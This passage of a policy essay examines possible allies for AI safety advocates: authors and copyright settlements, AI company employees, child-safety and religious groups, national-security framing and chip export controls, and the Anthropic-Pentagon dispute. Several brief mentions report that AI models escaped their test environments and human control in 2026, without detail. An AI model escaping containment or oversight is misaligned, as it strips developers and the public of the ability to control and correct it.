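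The cost argument looks weaker once the costs are estimated. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. At that price, a million books would cost $3 billion. If a leading developer spends $50 billion a year, that would be a one-time expense equal to about three weeks of its budget. A start-up with $500 million couldn't afford it.

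Licensing costs would therefore mostly remove small competitors. Some AI safety advocates might welcome that, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch, but critics of concentrated power would object. A developer could also avoid these costs by replacing novels with text generated by other models, or by training in a country with looser copyright law. And a model is more likely to learn how to attack a power grid from code and technical documents, many of which are free to use, than from novels.

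Among the artists' demands, AI safety advocates have the most reason to support disclosure, because it gives outsiders information that payment can't. The demand for payment is fair, but meeting it would probably do little for safety.

Payment can also end an alliance. Anthropic's settlement compensated authors for past copying but did not limit the models the company could train next. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the pirated copies were the authors' main source of leverage. Authors who accept the settlement may still worry about superintelligence, but they no longer have a lawsuit that could slow AI companies down.

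A licence with continuing royalties would change her interests even more, because she would earn more as the developer grew. Studios often own the rights to film writers' scripts, so a studio could settle with a developer while the writers were still angry. Such deals can also end, as Disney's partnership with OpenAI did when OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the end of the partnership affected the writers' talks. The studios saw less need to set a price for AI licences when none of them was about to sign one.

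AI safety advocates can prepare for settlements between artists and AI companies by making disclosure the shared demand and leaving artists to seek payment separately. A settlement would then resolve the claim for payment but not the demand for disclosure. Advocates should also expect awkward questions about funding, since Anthropic, which paid to settle with authors whose books it had pirated, also funds groups that campaign for AI regulation.

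### Employees of AI companies

Employees of frontier developers come closest to wanting what AI safety advocates want, and they have leverage over those companies much as writers do over studios. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* launched in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories. If employees persuade only their own company to slow down, a competitor may take the lead, so it makes sense for them to organise across the industry.

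It's hard to know how much the letter achieved. Pressure from staff may have made it easier for executives to endorse a slower pace that September, but the earlier escapes of AI models from test environments explain the endorsement at least as well.

Signing a letter also requires much less sacrifice than striking. The writers gave up nearly five months of work, whereas somebody can sign a letter and keep training models. Employees of AI companies have the power to go further. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But they were defending a chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Many people in these companies also own shares, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money.

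A conventional union would have trouble using this power for safety. American labor law makes employers bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but generally not over which products they develop. A union could raise the subject, as the writers did with AI, but the company could refuse to discuss it. Employees would then have to pressure the company into changing its mind, probably while rivals tried to recruit them.

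Whistleblower protection is more achievable, and unions, employees and AI safety advocates want nearly the same thing. California's SB 53 protects people who disclose serious health and safety risks from frontier models, and the state can fine companies that break the law, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The AFL-CIO asks for similar protection for workers who report harmful uses of AI. A joint bill could cover both a nurse who reports faulty hospital software and an engineer who reports that her company skipped a safety test.

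The AFL-CIO demands that workers be free to overrule an AI system. A similar rule could let an engineer refuse to help release a model until the company had finished its promised tests, without losing her job or her shares. Unions would understand the principle because they have long defended workers who refuse dangerous tasks, though the engineer would mostly be protecting people outside the company.

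## On what terms do child-safety and religious groups join?

Of all the complaints about AI, legislators find harm to children the hardest to ignore. State legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026), and then Governor Newsom signed more than ten in a single day. Many religious groups support the same laws, but they also object to AI for reasons that no safety test could address.

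### Why harm to children moves legislators

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about the methods he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Megan Garcia, who opposed the 2025 moratorium, sued another chatbot company over her son's death. Parents in such cases have to prove that a particular product harmed their child, which a court can decide without taking a view on the future of AI.

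A legislator can dismiss a forecast of extinction as speculation, but would find it hard to say that to Maria Raine, who brought a photograph of her son to the signing of the California laws on September 10, 2026. Politicians of both parties spoke there as parents. Newsom said that almost every day he wanted to throw away his four children's devices, and several lawmakers had taken their own children out of school to attend (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026).

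Many politicians also regret how long they took to regulate social media. In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, lost his son to sextortion (blackmail over sexual images). Speaking in support of a new conservative group, he said that the country had more than 20 years to protect children from social media and "dropped the ball" (Alliance for Better Future, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, 2026). AI safety advocates likewise argue that governments should act before the damage is obvious. Legislators accept that argument more readily for chatbots because they have seen what happened when they waited to regulate social media.

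The alliance's poll of likely voters found that 88% favoured banning chatbots from discussing ways to commit suicide, and 87% thought AI companies and their leaders should be liable if a court found their technology responsible for a child's suicide. The alliance had an interest in these results, and few people would answer no to either question. But that also makes such laws hard to campaign against. The trade group TechNet, for example, opposed one of the California laws by asking legislators to enforce existing laws and strengthen parental controls.

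### Would a chatbot law help prevent a catastrophe?

The strongest of the new chatbot laws is probably California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Before offering Californians a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children may use, a company must assess the risks to children and document how it will reduce them. The company also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide. By default, a child may use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

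The law is also the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits, Mondaq reports. Several of its requirements resemble those AI safety advocates want for frontier developers, but cover different dangers.

| Duty in Adam's Law | Nearest demand from AI safety advocates | What the chatbot duty misses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Weapons, hacking and loss of human control |
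| Independent child-safety audits | Independent audits of frontier developers | Security and the company's internal use of models |
| Warnings to parents, in some cases, when a child threatens self-harm | Reports of serious incidents | Dangerous behaviour by the model itself |
| Civil liability for breaking the law | Liability for catastrophic harm | Harm unrelated to children |
| Time limits and parental controls | None | Not applicable |

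Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations in which the user seems to be a depressed 14-year-old, and its chatbot suggests a crisis line every time. The company could do well in a child-safety audit even if the same model would help a chemist make nerve gas. The law also exempts many chatbots built for research or technical help, and any model that the company hasn't offered to the public. The second exemption is a serious gap for AI safety advocates, because some of the models that escaped human control in 2026 were unreleased.

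The law may still help them indirectly. It should create work for independent auditors, and officials who have learned to check a chatbot company's risk assessment will be better prepared to check a frontier developer's. Liability is probably the easiest part to extend to other harms. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as a product and hold the company liable for defects, people injured in an attack planned with a model's help could sue its developer on the same grounds.

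A federal bill called the KIDS Act might displace common law, the judge-made rules behind many injury lawsuits. Alliance for a Better Future (2026) warned that this could undo what grieving parents had won in court. The alliance also wanted the bill to include a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Forty-five attorneys general also opposed the bill. They expected it to displace state laws on chatbots and severely restrict new ones, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Federal Legislation*. The alliance, however, had praised the bill for its floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in place. The two sides may have read different drafts, or the wording may have been unclear. AI safety advocates would want a law on frontier models to protect stronger state laws too, and they could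 reasonably join the fight over this bill.

### Groups that work on both problems

Encode, a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, works on both child safety and frontier AI. Its work on AI bills in Republican states has drawn the kind of suspicion that Humans First met, despite the popularity of its cause. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* traces part of those states' conflict with the Trump administration to Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project. It points to Encode's staff who came from Democratic politics and its funding from the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar.

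The best evidence that child-safety groups will support rules on catastrophic risk is a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Common Sense Media, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside AI safety groups. The signatories wrote that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules than Congress.

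Common Sense Media, whose main cause is children, signed a letter that put frontier AI first and mentioned chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures that deserve attention. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice. A harder test would come if Congress offered these groups a strong children's law on condition that they drop their support for the audits.

### OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media

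AI companies can also ally with child-safety groups, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill that Common Sense had co-sponsored and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each then planned to put its own rules before California's voters in November 2026. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's included new bans on what AI systems children could use.

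Under the terms of either measure, if both passed, the one with more votes would prevail. If 60% of voters had approved Common Sense's rules and 62% had approved OpenAI's, only OpenAI's would have taken effect. A company with enough money for advertising could therefore defeat a popular proposal without persuading anyone to vote against it.

On January 9, 2026, the two organisations replaced their proposals with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would amend the state constitution. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. Companies would have to identify young users, give parents more control and stop aiming advertising at children. They would also have to prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

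In return, Common Sense gave up two of its original provisions, a ban on phones in schools and a right for families to sue major AI companies, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Two people familiar with the arrangement reportedly said that OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million to get the joint measure on the ballot.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups called the protections insufficient. Their complaint has some force because the measure lacked a right to sue, and lawsuits are how families such as the Raines brought the problem to public attention. Putting the rules in the constitution would also have made mistakes hard to correct, since changing the rules would have taken another statewide vote.

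Still, Common Sense avoided an expensive campaign against a far richer opponent, and it gained OpenAI's support for rules on an issue they had just fought over. The agreement doesn't seem to have stopped Common Sense from speaking out on other matters, since it signed the September letter, which argued that technology companies can't set the safety rules for their own products.

By then Newsom had signed Adam's Law, also with OpenAI's support. The company was already promoting ChatGPT for Teens, a version with built-in safeguards for users who say they are under 18 or who its system estimates are under 18, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. A law requiring safeguards burdens a company less if it has already built many of them. AI safety advocates can expect more of these agreements, because a developer can accept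 strict rules for teenagers' chatbots without changing how it trains its most capable models.

### Which side is the Alliance for a Better Future on?

The Alliance for a Better Future's own documents show that it wants AI regulated, though published accounts differ on whether it does or sides with the industry. At its launch on March 23, 2026, the alliance accused AI companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) counts it among the critics whom the White House's light rules were unlikely to satisfy. The alliance opposed the KIDS Act in June because it thought the bill was too weak.

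The confusion may come from the alliance calling itself "pro-innovation", or from the similar name of another group. Alliance for the Future was founded to oppose what it regards as panic about AI. In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, it praised the White House's framework and called for one national policy instead of fifty.

The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of the fight against the 2025 moratorium. Brad Littlejohn, who chairs its policy council, recalls a small group of conservatives who organised over Signal and met that September to plan for the next attempt. Their slogan, "no preemption without protection", meant they would accept Congress overriding state AI laws only if it provided strong protections of its own. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn, himself a member, credits the group with a "non-trivial" part in the moratorium's defeat.

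According to the launch announcement, nine organisations have representatives on the policy council, including the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The announcement also names the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative research institute, and *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) repeated this a week later. But an editor's note on *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) corrects an earlier version and states that Heritage is not part of the alliance. Without a statement from Heritage itself, it is safer to rely on the correction.

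The alliance shares some of AI safety advocates' concerns about powerful systems. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, wants AI agents "kept on a leash" so that none can do damage before anyone notices. However, in the Washington Examiner's *AI that works for Americans* (2026), she rejects "doomerism" and argues that America must beat China. She could probably support liability, testing and protection for state laws, but a long pause in American development would contradict her argument about China.

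The alliance didn't sign the September letter on catastrophic risk, although the Institute for Family Studies did. Member organisations can evidently go further than the alliance does, so AI safety advocates may do better to approach them individually.

### What do religious groups object to?

Religious groups often begin with the question of what a human being is, which most AI safety proposals don't address. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. The note describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, and AI as a product of that intelligence rather than another form of it. It says that people have dignity because God created them in his image, and that they would keep it even if a machine could do everything better than they could.

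The note also warns against idolatry, which means giving something people have made the place that belongs to God. AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but can't speak, because it at least appears to speak. People who turned to AI for the meaning they once sought in God would be worshipping humanity through its own work. Even a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer could be an idol, so this objection doesn't depend on AI being dangerous.

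Pope Leo XIV wrote his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, about AI. He warned that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). In the biblical story, people try to build a tower to heaven, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Christians often read it as a warning about pride and the limits of what people should try to create. Leo applies it to AI, which he fears will concentrate power, weaken truth and reduce people to data.

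Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers' rights during industrialisation. Catholic teaching values work partly because people develop their abilities and serve others through it, so a government payment to everyone who lost a job to AI would meet only part of the Church's concern. Leo XIV also warned that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy, as Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports.

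Littlejohn's case against some AI products also concerns human nature. He thinks companies are designing products to "hack the human person" for easy profit, and that this leaves young people without real relationships or skills. He doesn't want to stop innovation, and compares good regulators to engineers who can't stop a river but can keep it from flooding a town. On this view, the state may forbid a product because it offers a harmful substitute for something people need, even if nobody dies from using it.

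These beliefs overlap with AI safety advocates' demands for human control. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, in its discussion of weapons, also calls for serious attention to researchers' fears that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. But the agreement could end if the technical problems were solved. The Pro-Human declaration allows for its prohibition on superintelligence to end one day, and many AI safety advocates would then welcome the technology. Someone who regards it as a second Babel might want the prohibition to be permanent.

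The Vatican also has contacts with the companies that safety advocates want to restrain. Church leaders have met executives from firms including Google for nearly a decade, in talks known as the Minerva Dialogues. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). His presence doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the text, but a company gains some moral standing from appearing beside the pope, much as OpenAI did from its agreement with Common Sense Media.

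### Do congregations act on what their leaders say?

Religious leaders have issued many statements on AI, but there is much less evidence about what ordinary believers do. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the 2025 moratorium. A senator can't tell from these positions how many churchgoers would call the office about an AI bill, or vote against someone who supported a bill they opposed.

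The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares the importance Leo's encyclical gives AI with the importance Pope Francis gave climate change. The comparison does not cover whether Catholics changed their behaviour. Believers can admire a teaching without acting on it, a problem the US bishops also faced after their 1983 letter on nuclear arms.

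The Family Policy Alliance, a Christian organisation, went beyond statements in March 2026, when it announced a partnership with the Alliance for a Better Future to give its councils across the country policy proposals and advocacy tools for use in statehouses and schools. State councils can put steady pressure on legislators who rarely hear from a research institute in San Francisco. But the councils are professional advocates, so their work doesn't show that churchgoers themselves are organising.

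The partnership could also draw AI safety advocates into an unwanted dispute about gender identity. *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids* (DeRoche, 2026) lists "gender confusion", self-harm and suicide among the subjects the organisation wants to protect adolescents from. A progressive group might support audits of what chatbots tell children about suicide but refuse to help if the same audits treated information for transgender teenagers as a danger. Sponsors could avoid this by listing the harms that auditors must look for, instead of leaving each state to define "harmful content".

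AI safety advocates could test whether a congregation will help by first asking for something specific, such as sending parents to testify for a bill on AI audits. The number of parents who came would be better evidence of the congregation's willingness than another signature from a bishop.

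## What happens when AI safety is argued as national security?

Arguing that AI threatens national security lets AI safety advocates reach the officials who control exports, weapons and secret intelligence. Parents and clergy can get a legislator's attention but have little influence over these officials. Like advocates, military and intelligence officials already worry that terrorists or rival states will use AI to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. But many in the national security community also want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does, and advocates who fear losing control of such systems see that race as part of the danger.

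### How an issue becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when powerful people persuade others to treat it as one, a process they called securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism. Governments treat road deaths as an ordinary policy problem, but they have responded to terrorism with wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

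The process begins when someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state but sometimes an economy, a religious community or the climate. Theorists call this declaration a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the right audience accepts it, which may be the public, a legislature or other officials. The government can then take measures that the normal rules would have prevented.

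People have applied this to AI in two ways, one about the nation and one about humanity.

| Step | AI as a threat to the nation | AI as a threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat? | Officials, legislators and company executives | AI researchers and safety groups |
| What is in danger? | The country's security and its lead over rivals | Everyone |
| What is the threat? | China, or terrorists with AI | Uncontrolled AI, whoever builds it |
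| Who must accept this? | The president, Congress and the military | Several governments, including rivals |
| What exceptional measures follow? | Export bans, secrecy and military programs | Shared limits on development, with inspections |

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. The technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to humanity. Government texts either named an adversary and called for urgent action or described risks that ordinary regulation could manage, as President Biden's 2023 executive order mostly did.

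The two researchers also labelled themes in the texts and counted which ones appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times and "adversary" once. After adjusting for "risk" being a more common theme overall, "regulation" still appeared with it about three times as often as with "threat". "Militarization", by contrast, appeared about three times as often with "adversary" as with "risk". The sample is small, and a few long documents could have dominated the counts, but the results suggest that advocates who want regulation should talk more about managing risks than about defeating enemies.

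A warning written for Washington may fail with other governments whose help a global limit would need. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that competition with China makes Americans receptive to security controls on commercial AI, but that European firms with good experiences in Chinese markets are harder to persuade. China's government tends to treat AI threats as problems of social stability and national development, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026).

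Buzan and his colleagues were suspicious of securitization because they saw it as a failure to handle a problem through normal politics, as E-International Relations explains. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is serious enough to justify emergency action, and anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction will probably agree. But officials would hold the emergency powers and might use them for other purposes.

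### What advocates gain

Security agencies can run tests that nobody else can. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester needs to know how to build one, and that knowledge is secret. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed that year to give the government's new AI Safety Institute access to major models before release. As with unpublished audits, outsiders can't tell how hard a secret test was or whether the model failed it.

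The security argument can also bring in public money. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, a central subject in AI safety that few voters have heard of. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### The chip-control alliance

The biggest gain has been support for export controls on advanced chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and a government can count and stop shipments far more easily than it can stop an idea from spreading. China hawks, who favour tough policies toward Beijing, want the controls to hold back China's military, while some AI safety advocates hope a longer American lead would give developers time to work on safety. Anthropic has publicly argued for the controls, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned for them.

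The alliance did badly in 2025. In April, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but it relented in July. In August, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The deal weakened the case for controls, because paying the government doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose to the country.

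Supporters of controls then tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defense bill. It would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of the bill. In December, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those already allowed, for at least 30 months. The administration instead decided to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

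In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require a licence to export chips above one level of power, ban sales of chips above a higher level to hostile countries, and let Congress block a licence, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about the future of warfare. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it and shared a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating it. AI safety groups with Democratic staff or donors can expect similar attacks when they work with Republicans on China.

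A scandal in November helped the bills more than the committee vote had. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson soon described a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put three chip bills into the defense bill. The defense bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

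| Bill | What it would do | What supporters gave up or failed to get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote use of advanced chips in other countries | A ban that also covers the H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Little, since the text hardly changed |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | A complete ban on servicing machines already there |

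Trump had repeatedly said he opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the main ban would mostly write his existing position into law. Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 there. But a law would be harder to reverse than a president's position, and Trump had changed his on the H20 within months.

Eastland's account of the negotiations describes committee chairs and anger at Nvidia but doesn't mention AI safety groups. Those groups may have helped keep the bills alive until November. Still, fear of China seems to have contributed more to the alliance's success than fear of AI did.

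The tracking rule may be the most useful of these measures for safety. A government that knows where large numbers of advanced chips are can tell who might be able to train a dangerous model, and the same information could later help enforce an international agreement. The sales ban is less certain to help. If it lengthened the American lead over China from six months to a year, an American developer could spend the extra six months testing its next model or training a larger one, and none of the three bills requires testing. The GAIN AI Act might also have sped up American development by sending more chips to American companies.

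Nvidia and AMD argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Investors seem to expect that industry to grow. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% when it went public in December 2025, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported. But the share price isn't evidence that the company's chips are as good as Nvidia's, and The Korea Times reports that Chinese AI companies were still trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad a year later.

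### Is there a race with China?

The best-known attempt to combine AI safety with national security is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper argues against a crash program to build superintelligence because a rival that saw one under way could sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also proposes keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and strengthening America's chip industry.

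The national security argument gives a general who has never worried about runaway AI a reason to oppose a reckless project. But the threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each country can see what the other is building and judge when it becomes dangerous. A mistaken attack on a data center could start a war between nuclear powers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that many people who warn about China stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation.

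National security rhetoric has been useful to companies. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has opposed rules on training with copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America in its race with China. The same paper notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that democracies must develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Cruz used a version of that argument to defend the moratorium on state laws. If an AI safety group cites the race with China to win chip controls, opponents may use the same argument against it when it asks for mandatory audits at home.

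Believers in the race can cite China's spending, including a trillion yuan that Bank of China promised for AI, but a country can invest heavily in factories, phones and weapons that use AI without trying to build superintelligence. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against claims of a race to superintelligence than against the more modest claim that two military rivals are competing in AI.

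Chip controls may make sense even if only the modest claim is true. But talk of a race can start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel it has to compete once it believes the United States is racing. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look to another like preparations for attack, and both end up less safe.

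### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new center still tests models for weapons and hacking abilities, but it also evaluates foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that the government considers a burden on American companies.

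Neither government abandoned the dangers that AI safety advocates care about most. Britain's fund for alignment research came after its institute changed its name, so the institute was evidently still interested in controlling advanced AI. AI ethics advocates lost more. If AI safety advocates welcome a narrower institute because it keeps their subjects, they will find it harder to ask ethics groups for help with audits.

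The word "security" can mean different things. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI as a strategic asset that the country must defend against "sophisticated adversaries". Protecting models from theft is important because a terrorist group could end up with a stolen one, but a company could still lose control of a model that it had guarded perfectly.

The security argument may also encourage armed forces to use unreliable AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have used fears of an arms race and human extinction to replace established engineering standards with vaguer ones, making it easier for armed forces to adopt AI that would fail the older tests. This charge fits companies that sell to the military better than advocates who want limits on what those companies build. Still, a commander who believes China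 will deploy an AI weapon first has a reason to accept a higher risk of failure.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. When negotiations broke down in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and military contractors had to cut ties with Anthropic.

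Securitization theory describes this episode well. Hegseth said the nation was in danger, but he identified the threat as a company's restrictions on AI. He then used an exceptional power without giving the company notice or a chance to respond.

The courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The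 ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but doesn't ban Claude across the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on November 18 that the administration opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

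The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, because an army can't depend on software that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. Instead, the government made Anthropic's refusal so expensive that other developers may hesitate to set their own limits. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

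The dispute shows that working closely with security agencies gives a company little say over how they use AI. An advocacy group with no product to withhold would presumably have even less. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it doesn't show how the Pentagon would react to a rule about testing for biological weapons, which the Pentagon might well support.

### Did 2026 change the balance?

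American companies built the AI models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, so chip controls would not have prevented the escapes, but better testing and containment might have. The incidents gave safety advocates a security argument that doesn't depend on a foreign enemy such as China. Congress nevertheless made more visible progress that autumn on chip exports than on rules for American developers.

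Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The article also quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good" that month and promising to oppose any "globalist regulation".

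Cooperation with China has proved possible despite the race rhetoric. In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would share good practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump met Xi in China, Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so either side could easily deny or reinterpret it.

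The rivalry has continued during the talks. Eastland reports that in November, Bessent's own department and the National Security Council had the Commerce Department issue a rule to keep Chinese firms away from large clusters of advanced chips. The two policies can coexist while cooperation is limited to warnings and advice on testing. A joint limit on training would be much harder to combine with the rivalry, because each country would have to let the other inspect the data centers it most wants to keep secret.

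## Are opponents of Big Tech's power natural allies?

Critics of Big Tech object to a few American companies building the most powerful AI, a prospect that security officials mostly accept. These critics think a handful of executives and investors are making decisions for everyone without anyone's consent. AI safety advocates say much the same about the race to superintelligence. The two groups agree on the problem, but they often disagree about the solution and about whether to take money from one of the companies.

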